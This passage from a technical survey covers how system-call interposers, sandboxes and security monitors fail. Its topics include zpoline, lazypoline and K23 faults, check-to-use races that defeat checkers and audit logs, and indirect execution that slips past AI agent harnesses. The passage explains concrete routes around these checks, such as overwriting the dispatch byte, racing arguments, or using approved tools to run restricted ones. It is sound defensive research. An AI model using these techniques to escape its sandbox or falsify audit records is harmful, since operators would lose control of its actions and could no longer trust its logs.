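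None of these designers presents their tool as a security boundary on its own. Yasukata and colleagues state that zpoline "itself does not offer security enhancement", and Jacobs and colleagues make a similar disclaimer. Developers created Linux's Syscall User Dispatch feature for compatibility software such as Wine, which runs Windows programs on Linux and has to switch interception on and off very quickly, so the switch is a single byte in the process's own memory. Because a malicious program could find and change that byte, the Linux kernel documentation's *Syscall User Dispatch* page warns that the feature "should not be seen as a security mechanism". In *SysComb*, Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues (2026) reject lazypoline as a basis for security filtering, citing the same weakness.

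### Five ways that rewriting goes wrong

The disclaimers concern programs that attack the interposer. In *Clair Obscur*, Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues (2025) asked whether zpoline and lazypoline even catch every call and leave the program intact, as their designers had said. The team, which included one of lazypoline's authors, studied both designs, wrote small programs to trigger each suspected fault, and grouped the findings into five pitfalls.

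The most basic weakness is that the interposer may not be loaded. Both tools are normally preloaded through an environment variable that names their library. If a process starts another program with an empty environment, the new program runs with no interposer and no error message. Gómez Moreno and colleagues discovered this by accident when a utility in their own test suite, written to verify that interposition worked, started a program this way and disabled the interposer it was supposed to test. An agent running ordinary tools could also lose its interposer by accident, even if the interposer had never blocked any of its actions. lazypoline has a further weakness because a program can ask the kernel to turn off Syscall User Dispatch.

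An interposer that does load can still miss calls. zpoline misses system call instructions when it decodes the machine code incorrectly, and neither tool catches calls made before its library has loaded. Even `ls`, which lists files, makes more than 100 system calls before that point. Most are routine calls from the dynamic linker, but attackers have often targeted the linker, so a sandbox cannot treat them as harmless. Both tools also miss the few kernel services, such as reading the clock, that Linux provides through code in the program's own memory, without a system call instruction. This last gap matters little for containment, but it is a serious problem for software that runs several versions of a program in step and has to give them all the same answers.

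Misreading machine code can also damage the program. Instructions on x86 processors vary in length, and the two bytes of a system call instruction can occur by chance inside a longer instruction or in data stored among the code. zpoline may misidentify such bytes as a system call and overwrite them. lazypoline is safer in normal operation because it rewrites only what the processor has executed as a system call. But an attacker who controls the program's execution can make the processor execute bytes that were never meant as a system call, and lazypoline then corrupts them.

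The trick with low addresses weakens a common protection against bugs. A pointer that a programmer forgot to set usually holds address 0, known as null. Operating systems normally leave that part of memory empty, so a program that follows a null pointer crashes at once, which shows the programmer where the fault is. Zpoline and lazypoline put working code at address 0. Both tools use a processor feature to make reads and writes there fail as before, but a mistaken attempt to execute code there can succeed. With lazypoline, a program with this bug starts running the interposer's code and becomes very hard to debug.

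zpoline does check that each call came from an instruction it rewrote, using a map with one bit for every possible address in the program's memory. Gómez Moreno and colleagues object to the cost of this map, which reserves 32 terabytes of address space in every process. This looks like the weakest of their complaints. Only the parts of the map in use take up physical memory, and Yasukata and colleagues found that the entries for glibc and the dynamic linker needed just 27 pages of 4 kilobytes each. The cost could still matter on small devices or with a great many processes.

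Rewriting a program while it runs can cause errors when the program has multiple threads. lazypoline does not guarantee that both bytes of a new instruction appear at the same moment, so one thread may execute a half-changed instruction while another is writing it. It also lacks the steps that make the change take effect promptly on other processor cores, and it guesses the affected memory's original protection settings when restoring them. zpoline avoids these problems by rewriting the code before the program starts its threads, so it misses code that appears later.

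Gómez Moreno and colleagues divide the five pitfalls into nine faults. By their count, zpoline has five and lazypoline has six, with only two in common. lazypoline solved zpoline's main problem, missed instructions, but rewriting code during execution introduced problems that zpoline had avoided.

### K23, a repair in two phases

K23, the interposer that Gómez Moreno and colleagues built in response, rewrites only system-call instructions recorded in advance and handles all others by slower means. In an offline phase, the operator runs the program on harmless inputs while a logging library records the location of each instruction that makes a system call, as long as it is in code that the program cannot modify. The lists were short, from 7 instructions for a command that prints the current directory to 92 for Redis. K23 then locks the directory that holds the lists so that nobody can alter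 them while the program is in use.

When the program runs for real, K23 works as follows:

1. A separate tracing process takes control before the program's first instruction. It intercepts every system call during startup and disables the shortcut for services such as reading the clock, so those requests become ordinary system calls too.
2. The tracer checks that the environment variable names K23's library, and puts the name back if it is missing.
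3. Once the library has loaded, the tracer hands over what it has recorded and detaches. From then on, the library does the work inside the program.
4. The library sets up code at address 0, as zpoline does, and rewrites the listed instructions in a single pass. It saves the memory's protection settings beforehand and restores them afterwards.
5. The library turns on Syscall User Dispatch to catch calls from any instruction that is not on the list. It does not rewrite those instructions, so it avoids lazypoline's problems with data and threads.
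6. Both routes lead to the same interposition code. If a call arrives at address 0 from an instruction that is not on the list, K23 stops the program. It also does so if the program asks the kernel to turn off Syscall User Dispatch.
7. When the program starts another program, the library brings the tracer back and the process begins again.

The tracer is slow, but it runs only at startup, which is normally a small part of a program's life. Gómez Moreno and colleagues compared the resulting costs with those of the older tools. They timed a system call that does almost nothing, then measured how fast two web servers and two databases ran under heavy load:

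| Interposer | Time for one system call (no interposer = 1) | Average speed of servers and databases (no interposer = 100%) |
|---|---|---|
| zpoline, basic version | 1.13 | 98.9% |
| lazypoline | 1.38 | 98.3% |
| K23, basic version | 1.28 | 98.6% |
| K23 with null-pointer check and separate stack | 1.39 | 97.9% |
| Syscall User Dispatch alone | 15.30 | 56.7% |

The basic version of K23 leaves out the check on calls to address 0, so it does not fix the null-pointer pitfall. The full fix adds only about 2% overhead on these workloads. However, the interposer in these tests just passed each call on, so a real policy check would add more overhead.

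The tests also favored K23 because Gómez Moreno and colleagues used the same benchmarks in the offline phase, so the list contained nearly every instruction that mattered. A program that behaves differently than it did in the offline phase would make more calls through the slow fallback. They suggest using automated testing and analysis of the program's code to find more instructions in advance. They also note that startup is a larger share of the total for very short programs. Agents often run long series of short commands, so the figures for busy servers probably understate how much K23 would slow an agent down.

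K23 passed the tests for all nine faults. The same team found the faults, wrote the tests and designed the repair, so the results are good evidence that K23 fixes the known faults but little evidence of how it handles unknown ones.

### Who protects the interposer?

K23's threat model, which states the attacks the design is supposed to resist, includes an adversary who exploits flaws in the program to subvert the interposer. But Gómez Moreno and colleagues consider only attacks on the interposer's external state, such as environment variables. They leave attacks on its internal state out of scope, assuming that some separate mechanism protects it. The internal state includes the byte that switches Syscall User Dispatch on and off, the set of approved instruction addresses, and the stack on which the interposer keeps its working data.

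This assumption matters a lot because the tracer has already detached by the time the program's main code runs. K23 can stop the program from asking the kernel to turn off Syscall User Dispatch, since that request is a system call. But the processor overwrites a byte in memory directly, without a system call, so an interposer could catch every system call the program makes without detecting the overwrite.

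Jacobs and colleagues designed lazypoline so that no region of the program's code is exempt from interception, which leaves the switch byte as the main thing to protect. They call protecting it a "simple" memory isolation problem with many existing solutions.

The designers of all three tools mention memory protection keys as one solution. The operating system labels regions of memory with keys, and a processor register determines what the running code may do with each key. An interposer can unlock its own region on entry and lock it again on exit without a slow call into the kernel. But *Complets* (Sartakov, 2026) points out that the program can change the same register, also without involving the kernel. Keys alone therefore cannot isolate adversarial code. Researchers have tried to prevent programs from executing the instruction that changes the register, but Sartakov says people have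 mostly treated keys as protection against software faults.

Gómez Moreno and colleagues list about a dozen alternatives to keys, including hardware support for virtual machines and processor privilege levels that ordinary systems leave unused. Arm has announced a successor to its version of keys, in which the operating system manages the tables of permissions. Sartakov designed a way to use it that places a trusted monitor inside the process. Other code enters the monitor through a routine of fewer than 100 instructions, which is necessary because the new hardware can control which region a program jumps into, but not where in that region it lands. Sartakov tested the design on a software model of the processor. So the protection that K23 assumes may well be achievable, but it requires more than an ordinary library in an ordinary process.

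The kernel can reach all of a process's memory, so a program may be able to get the kernel to do what the hardware forbids the program to do directly. Systems that isolate memory within a process therefore usually have to intercept certain system calls, including those that open files and map them into memory. Jacobs and colleagues warn that missing even one such call may let an attacker bypass the isolation completely.

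The interposer thus needs isolated memory, which stays isolated only if the interposer misses nothing. This circular dependency does not necessarily defeat the design, because a designer can put both protections in place before any untrusted code runs. Jacobs and colleagues also suggest using lazypoline's complete interception to help secure lazypoline itself. But a gap in either protection can open a gap in the other, so they do not back each other up as independent protections would.

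Complete interception is still useful when a program does not tamper with the interposer. It records all of the program's system calls, including those from code the program generates and other programs it starts, and lets one policy apply to them all. Debuggers and compatibility software need this, and it would make a guard against accidents much more dependable than preloading does. But if a program can overwrite the interposer, interception is complete only until the program does so. In Anderson's terms, a checker that is not tamper-proof cannot remain always invoked. An agent that can write and run its own code determines what shares the interposer's memory, so its operator cannot assume that the program will leave the interposer intact.

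For users who need security, Yasukata and colleagues suggest adding filters inside the kernel, and the Linux kernel documentation recommends such filters in place of Syscall User Dispatch. Running the checker in a separate process also puts its state out of the program's reach, but some of what it has to check, such as a file name, is still in memory that the program can change.

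## Races between the check and the use

When a checker approves a request to open a file, it approves the file name it read. The kernel later reads the name itself and opens whatever the name leads to at that moment. If the name or what it leads to changes in between, the program gets a file that the checker did not approve, even though the checker was intact and the request passed through it. This is a check-to-use race, which much of the literature calls a time-of-check-to-time-of-use (TOCTOU) race.

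### Why the kernel reads the name again

Small arguments to a system call, such as a file descriptor or a process number, travel in the processor's registers. Watson calls these direct arguments. The kernel saves the registers as soon as the call arrives, and a checker inside the kernel works from the same saved copy. Other threads can't overwrite that copy because it is in kernel memory. Garfinkel notes one exception, the tracing facilities that let one process alter another's saved registers.

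A file name doesn't fit in a register, so the program keeps it in its own memory and passes the kernel only its address. It passes network addresses, lists of groups and data to be written the same way. Watson calls these indirect arguments. The kernel copies an indirect argument only when it reaches the code that needs it, because no single part of the kernel has the layout of every call's arguments. A checker at the entry point runs before that code, so it has to make its own copy.

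The kernel alone avoids this race because it copies the name once, into memory that programs can't reach, and applies its access rules to that copy. Adding a checker that reads the name separately creates the race, even though the checker and the kernel may each be correct.

In *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026) counted 407 system calls in Linux 6.14, of which 282 (69%) take at least one address in the program's memory. The address leads to a file name or file handle in 96 of those calls and to a network address in 8. Most of the others pass buffers or options that a security policy rarely examines.

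Garfinkel's outline of a race has three steps:

1. **Check.** A thread requests an operation, and the checker reads the arguments and approves them.
2. **Change.** Something alters the arguments, or the state that gives them their meaning.
3. **Use.** The kernel carries out the operation as it now stands.

The thread that makes a system call can't change the arguments while the checker decides, because the kernel has put it to sleep. But the program may have other threads that share its memory, and separate processes can share memory too. *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (Provos, 2003) describes this weakness in introducing Systrace, a confinement tool for several Unix-like systems. Like the rebuilt Janus, Systrace has a small kernel part that refers difficult decisions to a user-space process. While the kernel suspends one process to wait for that decision, a cooperating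 process can rewrite the arguments.

### The value and what it refers to

Watson distinguishes syntactic races, in which a value in the request changes, from semantic races, in which the value stays the same but its meaning changes. Garfinkel gives several examples of semantic races.

The best-known race involves symbolic links. A symbolic link is a file that contains the path of another file, and the kernel normally follows it. Suppose a policy lets a program write to one file but only read another, and a link points to the writable file. The checker follows the link and approves a request to write. If another process replaces the link with one to the read-only file before the kernel follows it, the kernel grants the program write access to the read-only file.

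Relative paths are vulnerable to a similar race. They start from the process's current working directory, so a path that goes up two levels and then down into another directory leads somewhere different if another process moves the working directory elsewhere in the file tree. On Linux, threads can also share a working directory, so one thread can change it while another's request is waiting.

Even an argument passed directly in a register can come to refer to something else after it is checked. A file descriptor is a number that indexes a table, and threads can share that table. Garfinkel describes a policy that permits one type of network connection on a certain port and forbids another. After the checker approves a descriptor for the permitted type, another thread can make the same number refer to the forbidden type. The number in the register never changes, so passing an argument directly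 protects only its value.

### Access, records and replacements

Watson's *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* concentrated on changes to the value, because these don't depend on the internals of a particular kernel. The paper sorts the results by what the race defeats:

- A time-of-check-to-time-of-use race defeats access control. One wrapper that Watson examined, for example, looked up each program's path in a database before letting it run, and the kernel could end up running a program with a different path.
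- A time-of-audit-to-time-of-use race defeats the record. The operation takes place, but the log or intrusion detector receives different arguments from the ones the kernel used.
- A time-of-replacement-to-time-of-use race defeats a checker that rewrites requests. Some wrappers confine a program by substituting a safe path or address for the one it supplied, and the race alters the substitute before the kernel reads it.

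Watson knew of no earlier research on races against records or replacements (the latter abbreviated TORTTOU). A false record is particularly troublesome because an investigator who reads it later sees no sign that anything is missing. In Watson's test of an experimental version of sudo that logged its users' commands, the attacker hid all further activity from the log by altering arguments.

Even when the checker replaces a system call's arguments with its own, the program can change them before the kernel reads them if they are stored in memory that the program can write to.

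### Microseconds are enough

Watson tested three packages: the Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit (GSWTK), CerbNG and Systrace. GSWTK came with 23 wrappers that could run on Unix, and 16 of them had at least one vulnerability. Watson attacked some of the 16 and identified the rest by reading their code. The other seven included one that counted system calls, one that examined their sequence, and one that denied all privileged operations. These three relied only on the number of the system call or on the kernel's own record of the process's privileges, and a program can't change either by writing to its own memory.

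The 16 of 23 figure indicates how often a useful policy depends on indirect arguments. It isn't an estimate for security products in general, because these were sample wrappers that came with a research toolkit.

Watson also measured the race window, the interval during which a change takes effect. The test machine's processor ran at 3.2 GHz, or 3,200 cycles per microsecond, so the windows were very short:

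| Where the decision was made | Window in processor cycles | Window in microseconds |
|---|---|---|
| In the kernel (GSWTK) | Often 5,000 to 15,000 | About 1.6 to 4.7 |
| In a user process (Systrace) | Over 100,000 | Over 31 |
| In a user process, for a request to run a program (sudo on Systrace) | Over 430,000 | Over 134 |

The window between the check and the use is longer when a user process does the checking, because the system must switch to that process and back, and may copy data each way. These switches also slow the program down. On an older, slower machine, Provos timed a trivial system call at 0.35 microseconds without Systrace, 0.46 when the kernel part of Systrace approved it, and 37.71 when the user process did.

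Watson succeeded every time against all three packages, and attacks on the shorter windows took no measurable extra effort. A faster checker therefore doesn't solve the problem. In the lecture slides *Concurrency and security* (2015), Watson advises readers to remember that "every narrow race window can be widened" in some unexpected way.

One of the systems Watson defeated was Sysjail, which used Systrace to confine even processes with full administrative privileges. According to OSnews' *cambridge researcher breaks opennetbsd systrace*, Sysjail's developers withdrew it and advised against using it, and the developers of NetBSD, a Unix-like operating system, disabled Systrace by default in their next release.

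### Three attempts to forbid link races

A link race requires someone to alter a link, so Garfinkel's team tried to prevent such races in Janus by forbidding the alteration. The paper describes three successive rules and why each one failed.

Garfinkel points out that resolving all symbolic links before checking the path, usually the first fix a designer considers, does not remove the race. Another process can still replace any part of the resolved path with a new link before the kernel uses it.

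The Janus team's first rule stopped the program from creating links to files that it couldn't already use freely, so a race between links it had created would do no harm. But the rule covered only links that the program created. The file system might already contain unsafe links, or another process might add some, and the program could move one of these into place by renaming it.

They then considered forbidding the program from creating or renaming links. This closes the gap in the first rule, but the program can still rename directories. A link may contain a relative path, whose destination depends on the names of the directories around it. Moving directories can therefore put a different link at the approved name, or make an existing link point somewhere new, without changing any link. Garfinkel notes that the problem remains even if someone verifies every reachable link before the program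 starts.

The last attempt was to forbid access through links. Janus would examine each file before allowing access, refuse if it was a link, and add an option to the request that made the kernel refuse too if a link had appeared there since the check. This option moves part of the check to the moment of use, but it applies only to the last component of the path. Any directory earlier in the path may also be a link, so the option is enough only for a path with a single component.

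Each rule blocks the attack that broke the previous one. They all fail because they restrict the operations the designer knew about, but security depends on which file the name leads to when the kernel uses it, and many operations can change that. Command denylists fail for a similar reason. Garfinkel concludes that forbidding operations doesn't seem able to produce a general solution that handles links well.

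Garfinkel instead proposes making programs use files in a way that is safe to check. A program can follow a path one component at a time, entering each directory and examining the next component from there. As long as no other thread shares its working directory, no other process can switch the starting point between steps, so the program can rely on each step and a checker can approve it without a race.

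Few programs take such care, but a preloaded library could convert their ordinary requests into the careful sequence, and Janus could refuse any request that doesn't follow it. The library would then need no protection, because a program that bypassed it would only make requests that Janus refuses. Garfinkel also suggests having a separate process open files on the program's behalf.

### Copying the arguments or protecting the memory

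The most direct repair for changes to an argument's value is to have the checker and the kernel read the same copy. The rebuilt Janus did this with its kernel module. When a call arrived, the module used a table to find which of the call's arguments were in the program's memory and copied those into a kernel buffer reserved for the calling thread. It then redirected the call's pointers to the buffer and set a flag that let the kernel read that call's arguments from there. The user-space part of Janus read the same buffer when deciding whether to allow the call.

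Garfinkel preferred this method because it is easy to verify. Untrusted programs can't write to kernel memory, however many threads they have. The method took up about a quarter of a module with fewer than 2,000 lines of code. The flag is a risk because Janus used it to turn off the check that normally rejects arguments located in kernel memory. If the module failed to redirect a pointer, the program might gain access to that memory.

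Leaving the arguments in the program's memory and making that memory safe requires less kernel code, but the designers who tried it ran into more trouble:

- Earlier versions of Janus copied arguments into a read-only area within the program's own memory. The area stayed read-only only if Janus correctly policed every system call that can rearrange memory. Doubts about that, and about speed, led the team to abandon the method.
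- CerbNG marked the memory pages that held the arguments as read-only during the call. A page also contains unrelated data, so an innocent thread that tries to update its own data may fail unexpectedly. The protection must also cover every other way of writing to the same physical memory. Watson found several flaws in CerbNG's version.
- A checker can refuse to let a program create threads or share memory. Garfinkel considered this workable for many programs, because relatively few Linux applications used threads in 2003, and Janus itself didn't support programs with multiple threads.

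The research system SLIC extended the copying idea to the whole kernel. Each thread had a cache of the arguments that the kernel or a checker had already copied, and all later reads came from the cache. According to Watson, this avoids the trouble with shared pages but is considerably slower. It also requires replacing the kernel's own copying routines.

Watson credits Lee Badger with suggesting another approach, which was to accept that races happen, look for harmful changes after the call, and then remedy them. Watson doubted that this could work well because some calls, such as those that open a network connection or delete a file, have complex side effects. The state can also change around the later check, just as it can around the earlier one.

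Watson's broader objection is that caches and memory protection prevent only changes to an argument's value. Even when a file name is safely in the kernel, another process can replace a link in its path.

### Systrace on paper and in practice

Provos's paper described a design that also handled links. Systrace would resolve every link and relative path in a file name and give the kernel the result in place of the original argument. Since the resolved name should contain no links, the kernel would not follow any. If someone put a link in the path after the check, the call would fail instead of reaching the wrong file.

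Provos also put the substituted name in a kernel memory buffer that the program could read but not write. The paper contrasts this with MAPbox, an earlier sandbox that put rewritten arguments on the program's stack, where another thread could change them after the check. Provos concluded that the two measures together made such evasion impossible.

Watson found that the versions OpenBSD and NetBSD distributed instead copied the replacements into the "stack gap", a reserved area of the program's own memory. The program's threads share that area, so the replacements were not protected from them. Watson also found that on OpenBSD, even a program without threads could arrange for another process to share the area. The distributed code therefore had the same weakness that the paper had criticized in MAPbox.

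NetBSD's developers soon removed Systrace. *Rationale on removing systrace from NetBSD*, a blog post by hubertf (2008), collects their reasons. Christos Zoulas explained that another thread could overwrite an argument after Systrace had placed it but before the call executed. David Laight added that each process had only one stack gap, the space where Systrace placed arguments, so two simultaneous calls from a non-malicious program would compete for it. He also argued that Systrace must pass the kernel a protected copy of an argument even when it approves the argument unchanged. The post adds that the problem became more pressing as NetBSD improved its handling of threads and multiple processors.

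The next year, a user asked why NetBSD had dropped Systrace when it had been so useful. In *Re*, a message to the NetBSD users' mailing list, christos (2009) replied that it gave "a false sense of security" and would remain of little use until someone saved the arguments in the kernel before inspection, "as the paper suggests". OpenBSD kept Systrace until version 6.0 in 2016, according to a reader's comment under LWN's *OpenBSD 6.0* (2016).

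The systems that Watson defeated did not fully implement the published design, so none of this refutes it. A Systrace user could not easily have known this, because the policies, the interface and the behavior with ordinary programs would have been the same with the copy in either location.

### Linux's filters and the seccomp warning

Linux's own system call filter, seccomp, avoids races over argument values by not following pointers. A seccomp filter is a small program inside the kernel that receives the system call number and the register values but can't read the memory those values point to. *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)*, in the Linux kernel documentation, gives this restriction as the reason users of the filters can't fall prey to check-to-use attacks. The restriction also means that a filter can forbid opening files altogether but can't permit some file names and refuse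 others.

Seccomp's user notification feature appears to remove that limit, because the supervisor process can read the file name from the program's memory while the call is paused. The supervisor can then either supply a result itself, in which case the kernel never executes the original call, or tell the kernel to continue.

Letting the call continue brings back the old race, because the kernel then reads the name from the program's memory, where another thread may have changed it during the pause. The Linux manual therefore warns that security decisions made this way are "inherently race-prone". The record of that change to the manual credits Jann Horn of Google with reporting the issue, and Christian Brauner and Kees Cook with helping to write the warning.

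The supervisor may use the continue response, which lets a call proceed, only if it is sure that the kernel or some other security mechanism would stop the call if its arguments became unsafe. For example, a container manager acting as the supervisor has more privileges than the programs inside the container (an isolated environment that shares the host's kernel). It may attach a disk that those programs couldn't attach themselves, and let through the requests that they could have made without help, because the kernel still decides whether those requests are permitted.

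The kernel documentation advises developers to copy all arguments into the supervisor's memory before making a decision, so that the decision is "atomic", meaning that the supervisor judges a single version of the request that cannot change partway through. But if the supervisor then tells the kernel to continue, the kernel reads the program's version again, which may have changed since the check. Copying the arguments prevents this race only if the supervisor performs the operation itself, using the copy that it checked.

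Even while a call is paused, a signal can make the program abandon it and reuse the memory that held the file name. The supervisor would then act on whatever that memory now contains. According to the manual, the supervisor should check that the call is still waiting after every read, before using the data. For the same reason, the supervisor can never safely write into the program's memory, so it cannot replace arguments there as Systrace did.

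The limits of seccomp have led researchers back to copying arguments inside the kernel. Jia, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Programmable System Call Security with eBPF*, observe that the notifier brings back the old user-space designs along with their races and delays. They built richer filters using eBPF, a system for running small, verified programs in the kernel. To examine a file name, these filters can either copy it into memory that only the kernel can access or block the program from writing to it during the check and afterwards. Both methods resemble the repairs of twenty years earlier, but they are now part of a general filter. The filters ran on a modified version of Linux 5.15, so an ordinary user can't simply adopt them. Because the filters protect argument values, Watson's objection about links would still apply.

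### Security monitors that only watch

Many current security tools use eBPF to record system calls rather than block them, which exposes them to the race against records that Watson described. Houssel and colleagues explain that a monitor at the entrance to a system call can log an innocent file name while the kernel opens a suspicious file. They examined the attack signatures of two such tools and found that 30 of the 41 system calls in Falco's (73%) and 14 of the 19 in Tracee's (74%) take an address in the program's memory.

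These percentages measure exposure, and some of the exposed arguments may not matter to a given signature. But Falco has had actual vulnerabilities of this kind. *PT-2021-20162 · Falco · Falco* (2021), an entry in Positive Technologies' vulnerability database, describes how a local user could evade detection with a program that alters the arguments of its system calls. Falco's developers fixed the flaw in version 0.29.1. Another entry, *PT-2022-17784 · Falco · Falco* (2022), followed less than a year later. It describes arguments that Falco read when a call was finishing, after the kernel had used them, so the program could replace them with something harmless before Falco read them. Version 0.31.1 dealt with this flaw, which the entry describes as architectural.

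Reading the arguments later is therefore no safer if the monitor still reads them from the program's memory. To avoid the race, the monitor has to read the copy that the kernel uses. It can do this at Linux's security module hooks, which run deeper in the kernel, after the arguments have been copied, and can allow or deny the operation. Houssel and colleagues compared four types of eBPF program and credit only the type that attaches to these hooks with strong resistance to races.

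A monitor that uses these hooks records which operation took place but can't always identify the system call that requested it, because several different calls may lead to the same hook. The hooks also cover only operations on which the kernel makes an access decision. Houssel and colleagues leave open whether this coverage is enough for a complete history of a system's activity.

### Why repaired races come back

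Privileged programs that check their own file names are also vulnerable to races, because what a name refers to can change between the check and the use. Container runtimes, the programs that set up containers, are a current example. A runtime must attach files and directories at paths that an attacker may partly control. It checks a path and then passes the name to the kernel, which resolves it again. Naeem and Henry (2026) studied several such flaws in *Taking Time Out of TOCTOU*, including one from 2021 in runc, a widely used runtime. Half of the time, the window between check and use in the runc flaw lasted no more than 28 microseconds.

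In Naeem and Henry's tests, an unaided attack on the vulnerable version of runc succeeded in 603 of 2,000 runs. A developer who tried the attack once would have had about a 70% chance of seeing it fail, so a failed attack is poor evidence that the bug is fixed. Naeem and Henry built a testing tool, Chronos, that pauses the program just before the use until the attacker's change is complete. With Chronos, the attack succeeded in all 100 runs. Chronos pauses the program with seccomp user notification, which is useful for testing security decisions because of the same delay that makes it unsuitable for making them.

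Researchers using Chronos found incomplete repairs in chrony, which keeps a computer's clock accurate, and rpm, which installs software. In both, the developers had protected some paths, but the program still looked up others by name. Debian's security tracker also listed one rpm package as fixed although it contained the incomplete repair. When runc's developers fixed a 2021 flaw, they introduced another, because a new check examined the destination of a path and did not detect that the path itself was a link.

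A sound repair is for the program to open the file or directory once, check what it has opened, and then use the resulting file descriptor instead of the name. If the program later goes back to the name, it has the race again. Linux supports this repair unevenly. When opening a file, a program can ask the kernel to keep the whole lookup beneath a chosen directory. The traditional call for mounting file systems accepts only names and has no such option, although newer calls accept descriptors.

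## Indirect execution and other effects the monitor does not see

A checker can miss much of what a program causes even if it reads every request correctly and without a race. Indirect execution means getting an effect through a permitted program that runs other code or acts on the requester's behalf. The checker examines the request to the permitted program, but the effect comes from a later step, often in another process.

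### What a harness approves when it approves a program

Permitted build tools and test runners, like interpreters, exist to run other code. A build tool follows the instructions in a project's build files, and a test runner executes the project's tests. A coding agent needs these programs constantly, and it often writes the scripts, build files and tests itself. A rule that allows such a program therefore also allows code that did not exist when the rule was written.

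An agent that is allowed to build a program but not run it can still cause code to run, because build recipes and compiler plugins execute during the build. The harness design in *L3M* (2026) therefore gives the build its own sandbox with no network access, regardless of who is allowed to run the result later.

*Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by NVIDIA's AI Red Team, explains why checks in the harness are insufficient. The harness can inspect a tool call and its arguments before anything runs, but once the tool passes control to a subprocess, the harness can't see or control what happens. Attackers exploit this by using an approved tool to run a restricted one. The team therefore recommends applying restrictions through the operating system, which can cover every process in the sandbox regardless of how it started. It regards command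 lists as a backup in case the sandbox is misconfigured.

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much a harness misses. They took 38 rules, such as running the tests before committing a change, from the instruction files of 15 software projects. For each rule, a coding agent generated two recorded sessions that obeyed it and three that broke it. One broke it through a direct tool call, one inside a script, and one through a command that looked harmless. The researchers then replayed all 190 sessions under several policy systems.

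Three of these systems monitored tool calls: a language model that judged each call, a set of text patterns, and a tool that tracked information passing between calls. They detected 34% to 40% of the violations, while ActPlane, which applies its rules inside the Linux kernel, detected 77.2%. The three systems did about as well as ActPlane on direct violations but detected almost none of the hidden ones. Most of ActPlane's misses came from rules that a language model had translated too narrowly from plain English.

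Zheng and colleagues designed these sessions to expose the weakness, so the percentages don't show how often agents take indirect paths in ordinary work. The failure on hidden violations is still informative because it follows from where the checks run. A checker could read a script before allowing it to run, but it would have to predict what the script and any programs it starts will do.

Even with the check in the kernel, an ActPlane rule that names a particular command misses a different program that does the same job, just as a denylist would. The kernel can still see that program's file and network operations, so a rule about those operations would catch it.

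### Permissions that a child process inherits

Even a monitor that sees every process may be unable to determine which accesses to allow. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (Roy, 2026) describes a harmless task with this problem. An agent works on a program that simulates fluid flow, and some of the program's files contain unpublished or licensed models. The compiler has to read those files to build the program, but the agent must not, because anything it reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine.

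Neither the container nor the harness's permission rules or sandbox could express this policy. The agent starts the compiler from its own shell, and both run under the same user account. When a protected file is opened, a read by the compiler looks the same as a read by the agent, and the two differ only in purpose and in where the contents go afterwards. Roy concludes more generally that matching the text of a command doesn't control the opening of a file, that a rule about a path can't specify which program may read it, and that a permission inherited by a child process can't distinguish the build from whatever started it.

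Tracking process ancestry in the kernel comes closer to containing the agent. Roy considered ActPlane, which gives every program the agent starts the same label as the agent. If a rule stops anything with that label from reading the protected files, the compiler can't read them and the build fails. An exception for the compiler makes the build work, but the agent can use the exception too, because it decides when and how to start the compiler.

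The compiler also returns error messages that quote lines from the files it rejects, and the agent needs those messages to correct its mistakes. Roy calls a compiler that the agent can run, and whose output it can read, "a reader by proxy". A complete policy would therefore have to limit both which files the compiler opens and what it returns.

An ordinary user can approximate this by keeping the protected files under a second account and letting the agent request a build through a narrow channel. Someone other than the agent owns the build recipe, and a filter controls the reply. A reply containing only pass or fail doesn't help the agent fix errors, but an error message may include part of a protected file. Roy analyzes one deployment and doesn't assume a hostile agent, so the difficulty arises even without an attack.

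### Helpers with permissions of their own

A program can also cause an effect by sending a request to a process that is already running. That process isn't a descendant of the program, so a sandbox around the program and its descendants doesn't cover it.

Garfinkel calls such routes indirect paths to resources. The direct paths to the file system are the system calls that open, rename and delete files, and most monitoring tools guard them. But a program that can't open any file may still create one by crashing, because the kernel can save a crashed program's memory to disk. Local sockets, which processes on the same machine use to communicate, appear as names in the file system, so a program allowed to create a socket can also add an entry to a directory without opening a file.

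Garfinkel's main example of an "unhelpful process" is a service that looks up user accounts for other programs. A confined program that can use the service's socket can obtain any information the service will provide, including information from files that the policy forbids. A policy author may allow this access because it looks like permission to read one more file. If the program can also create sockets in the same place, it may be able to impersonate the service and give false account data to other programs.

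*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a helper program can cause damage without anyone breaking into it. Tymshare, a company that sold computer time, kept a compiler in a system directory. The compiler recorded usage statistics there, so the operating system let it write to any file in the directory. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the billing data.

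The compiler had permissions from two sources, its user and its own installation, and no way to specify which it was using for a given request. Hardy explains that checking the file name in the compiler would not have been a good fix, because its programmers had written the code before that directory had a name, the directory contained other sensitive files, and some users might have had a legitimate reason to send output there. Tymshare added a system call for choosing between the two sources, but some programs soon needed more than two.

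Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and authorize their holder to use it. The user gives the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. A user without access to the billing file can't provide a capability for it, so the compiler doesn't need to check whose permission applies.

Agent software can produce the same confusion. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's tools to system calls and the software that runs them to a kernel. In many open-source agents, add-ons can change which program runs when the agent uses a trusted tool. Pirch and colleagues conclude that sandboxing is effective only "if all relevant effects are mediated", so one helper tool outside the sandbox can be enough to defeat it.

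### Two processes and the confinement problem

Unix lets one process pass an open file descriptor to another. The receiver can then use the file or network connection without opening it, so a monitor that checks only opening will misjudge what each process can access. Passing a descriptor resembles passing a capability, and programs do it for good reasons.

Garfinkel describes two sandboxed processes, one that can read sensitive data but can't use the external network, and another that can use the network but can't read the data. If both can reach the same local sockets, the first can pass data or an open file descriptor to the second, which can send the data out. The data leaks even though each process satisfies its own policy. Blocking descriptor passing would not prevent this, because processes can also exchange data through shared memory and other channels. Garfinkel notes that the extreme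 form of this problem is the confinement problem.

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) defines confinement as running a program so that it can't transmit information to anyone except its caller. This is narrower than containment, since a confined program may still give wrong answers. Lampson considered leaks particularly hard to deal with because they usually leave no sign, whereas a caller who receives a wrong answer has evidence of it.

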